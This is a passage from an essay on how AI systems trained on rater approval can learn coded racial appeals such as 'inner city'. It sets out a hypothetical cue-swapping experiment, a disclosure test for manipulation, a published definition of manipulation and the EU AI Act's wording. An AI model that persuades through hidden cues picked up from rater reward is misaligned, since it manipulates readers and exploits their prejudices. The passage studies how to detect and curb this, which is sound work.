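Dai's doubt has less force when the people persuaded would themselves reject the influence. People who disagree about welfare can still agree that an argument for cutting it shouldn't gain support just because it uses "inner city" instead of "low-income". The résumé test relies on the same kind of limited agreement. Many hard cases remain, but developers could reduce some kinds of coded persuasion without first settling what good reasoning is.

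### Swapping the cue

The priming experiments suggest a way to measure a coded appeal's influence on raters, which a critic can only allege. The following hypothetical test is inferred from those experiments. A developer first measures raters' racial resentment. Several weeks later, the developer takes an argument against a housing programme for "inner city" families and writes a second version about "small-town" families. Each rater reads one version, chosen at random, and says whether it is better than a standard alternative.

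Suppose 1,600 white American raters take part, half of them high in resentment, with 400 in each combination of group and version. The table shows how often they prefer the argument to the alternative.

| Raters | "Inner city" | "Small-town" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resentment | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Low resentment | 46% | 50% | −4 |
| All | 53% | 50% | +3 |

The difference between the two groups is 10 − (−4) = 14 points. This is the interaction from the priming equation, with approval as the outcome. Its standard error is about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average rise of 3 points has a standard error of 2.5, so on its own it would not be clear evidence of any effect. An equal rise in both groups would have been ordinary persuasion rather than priming.

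The developer could then repeat the test with a critic who explains what the phrase suggests. Suppose resentful raters ignore the critic and still approve 60% of the time, while approval among the others falls from 46% to 36%. Average approval of the coded version is now 48%, below the 50% for the plain version, so training would no longer favour the phrase. But the gap between the groups has grown from 14 points to 24. A critic can therefore improve the training signal, which may be enough for training an AI system, without making anyone's judgement less affected by racial attitudes.

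Swapping the cue changes more than race, because small-town poverty may call up different ideas about crime and cost, and some raters may like small towns. The developer should try several replacements, along with a version that mentions no place. That version isn't a perfect control either, because readers may imagine a place, as viewers of Gilliam and Iyengar's crime report imagined a suspect when none was shown.

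Someone also has to choose which phrases to test, and the obvious candidates are those that became much more common during training and those that critics complain about. Testing hundreds of phrases on 1,600 people each would be expensive, though having the same raters judge many different answers could reduce the cost. When a phrase fails the test, the developer could give both versions of the argument the average of their two scores. Using the phrase would then add no reward, and the argument itself would keep most of its reward.

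### Rules about hidden influence

A developer can also tell a system not to influence people in ways it would have to hide. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave and that the company uses in training. One of its tests for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that models need broad principles to handle new situations well, although specific rules are more predictable and easier to test.

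If the system applies this test honestly, it should catch deliberate use of "inner city" to stir up resentment, but it is unlikely to catch a system that uses the phrase only because raters preferred it. If asked how it was influencing the reader, such a system could describe its argument about the cost of housing without omitting anything it had a record of.

Developers could fill this gap by giving the system the results of a cue-swapping experiment. They might tell it, for example, that the phrase raises approval by 10 points among people high in racial resentment and lowers it among others. The system would then pass the test only if it were comfortable telling readers about this effect. However, developers would be relying mainly on the experiment to detect the hidden appeal, and the rule would only determine what to do with the result.

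*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's ability to make their own decision. Unlike an older definition the paper cites, this one does not require the influence to be intentional, so it can apply to a phrase that a system picked up from raters' choices.

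They also distinguish the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Rational persuasion can cause harm, as when good arguments about nutrition convince someone to give a child a meal that contains an unsuspected allergen. But manipulation is usually thought to wrong people even when the outcome is fine. On this view, a coded argument for a sensible welfare policy is still objectionable.

It is hard to decide when an output exploits a bias, because people rely on mental shortcuts all the time and almost any vivid example takes advantage of one. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice, since one message often contains both. For example, an answer about welfare could give accurate figures and also mention the "inner city". A cue-swapping test would at least show how much of the approval came from the phrase.

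The European Union's AI Act bans certain subliminal and manipulative techniques. The 2023 draft, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It bans a technique only if it aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

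This wording doesn't seem to require that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, because an effect is enough. But the word "purposefully" may exclude a cue that training favoured by accident. Such a cue would then be covered only if it counted as subliminal, which is doubtful because readers can see the words. A court could decide either way whether it is "beyond a person's consciousness".

The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude most coded phrases anyway. A slightly more favourable opinion of a welfare cut does little harm to the person who holds it, and the effect on the people who lose the benefit depends on many other voters and politicians. It would also be hard to show that the phrase changed any particular reader's decision. The draft mentions the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so comparing randomly chosen groups in a cue-swapping test might provide better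 evidence than any single reader's report.
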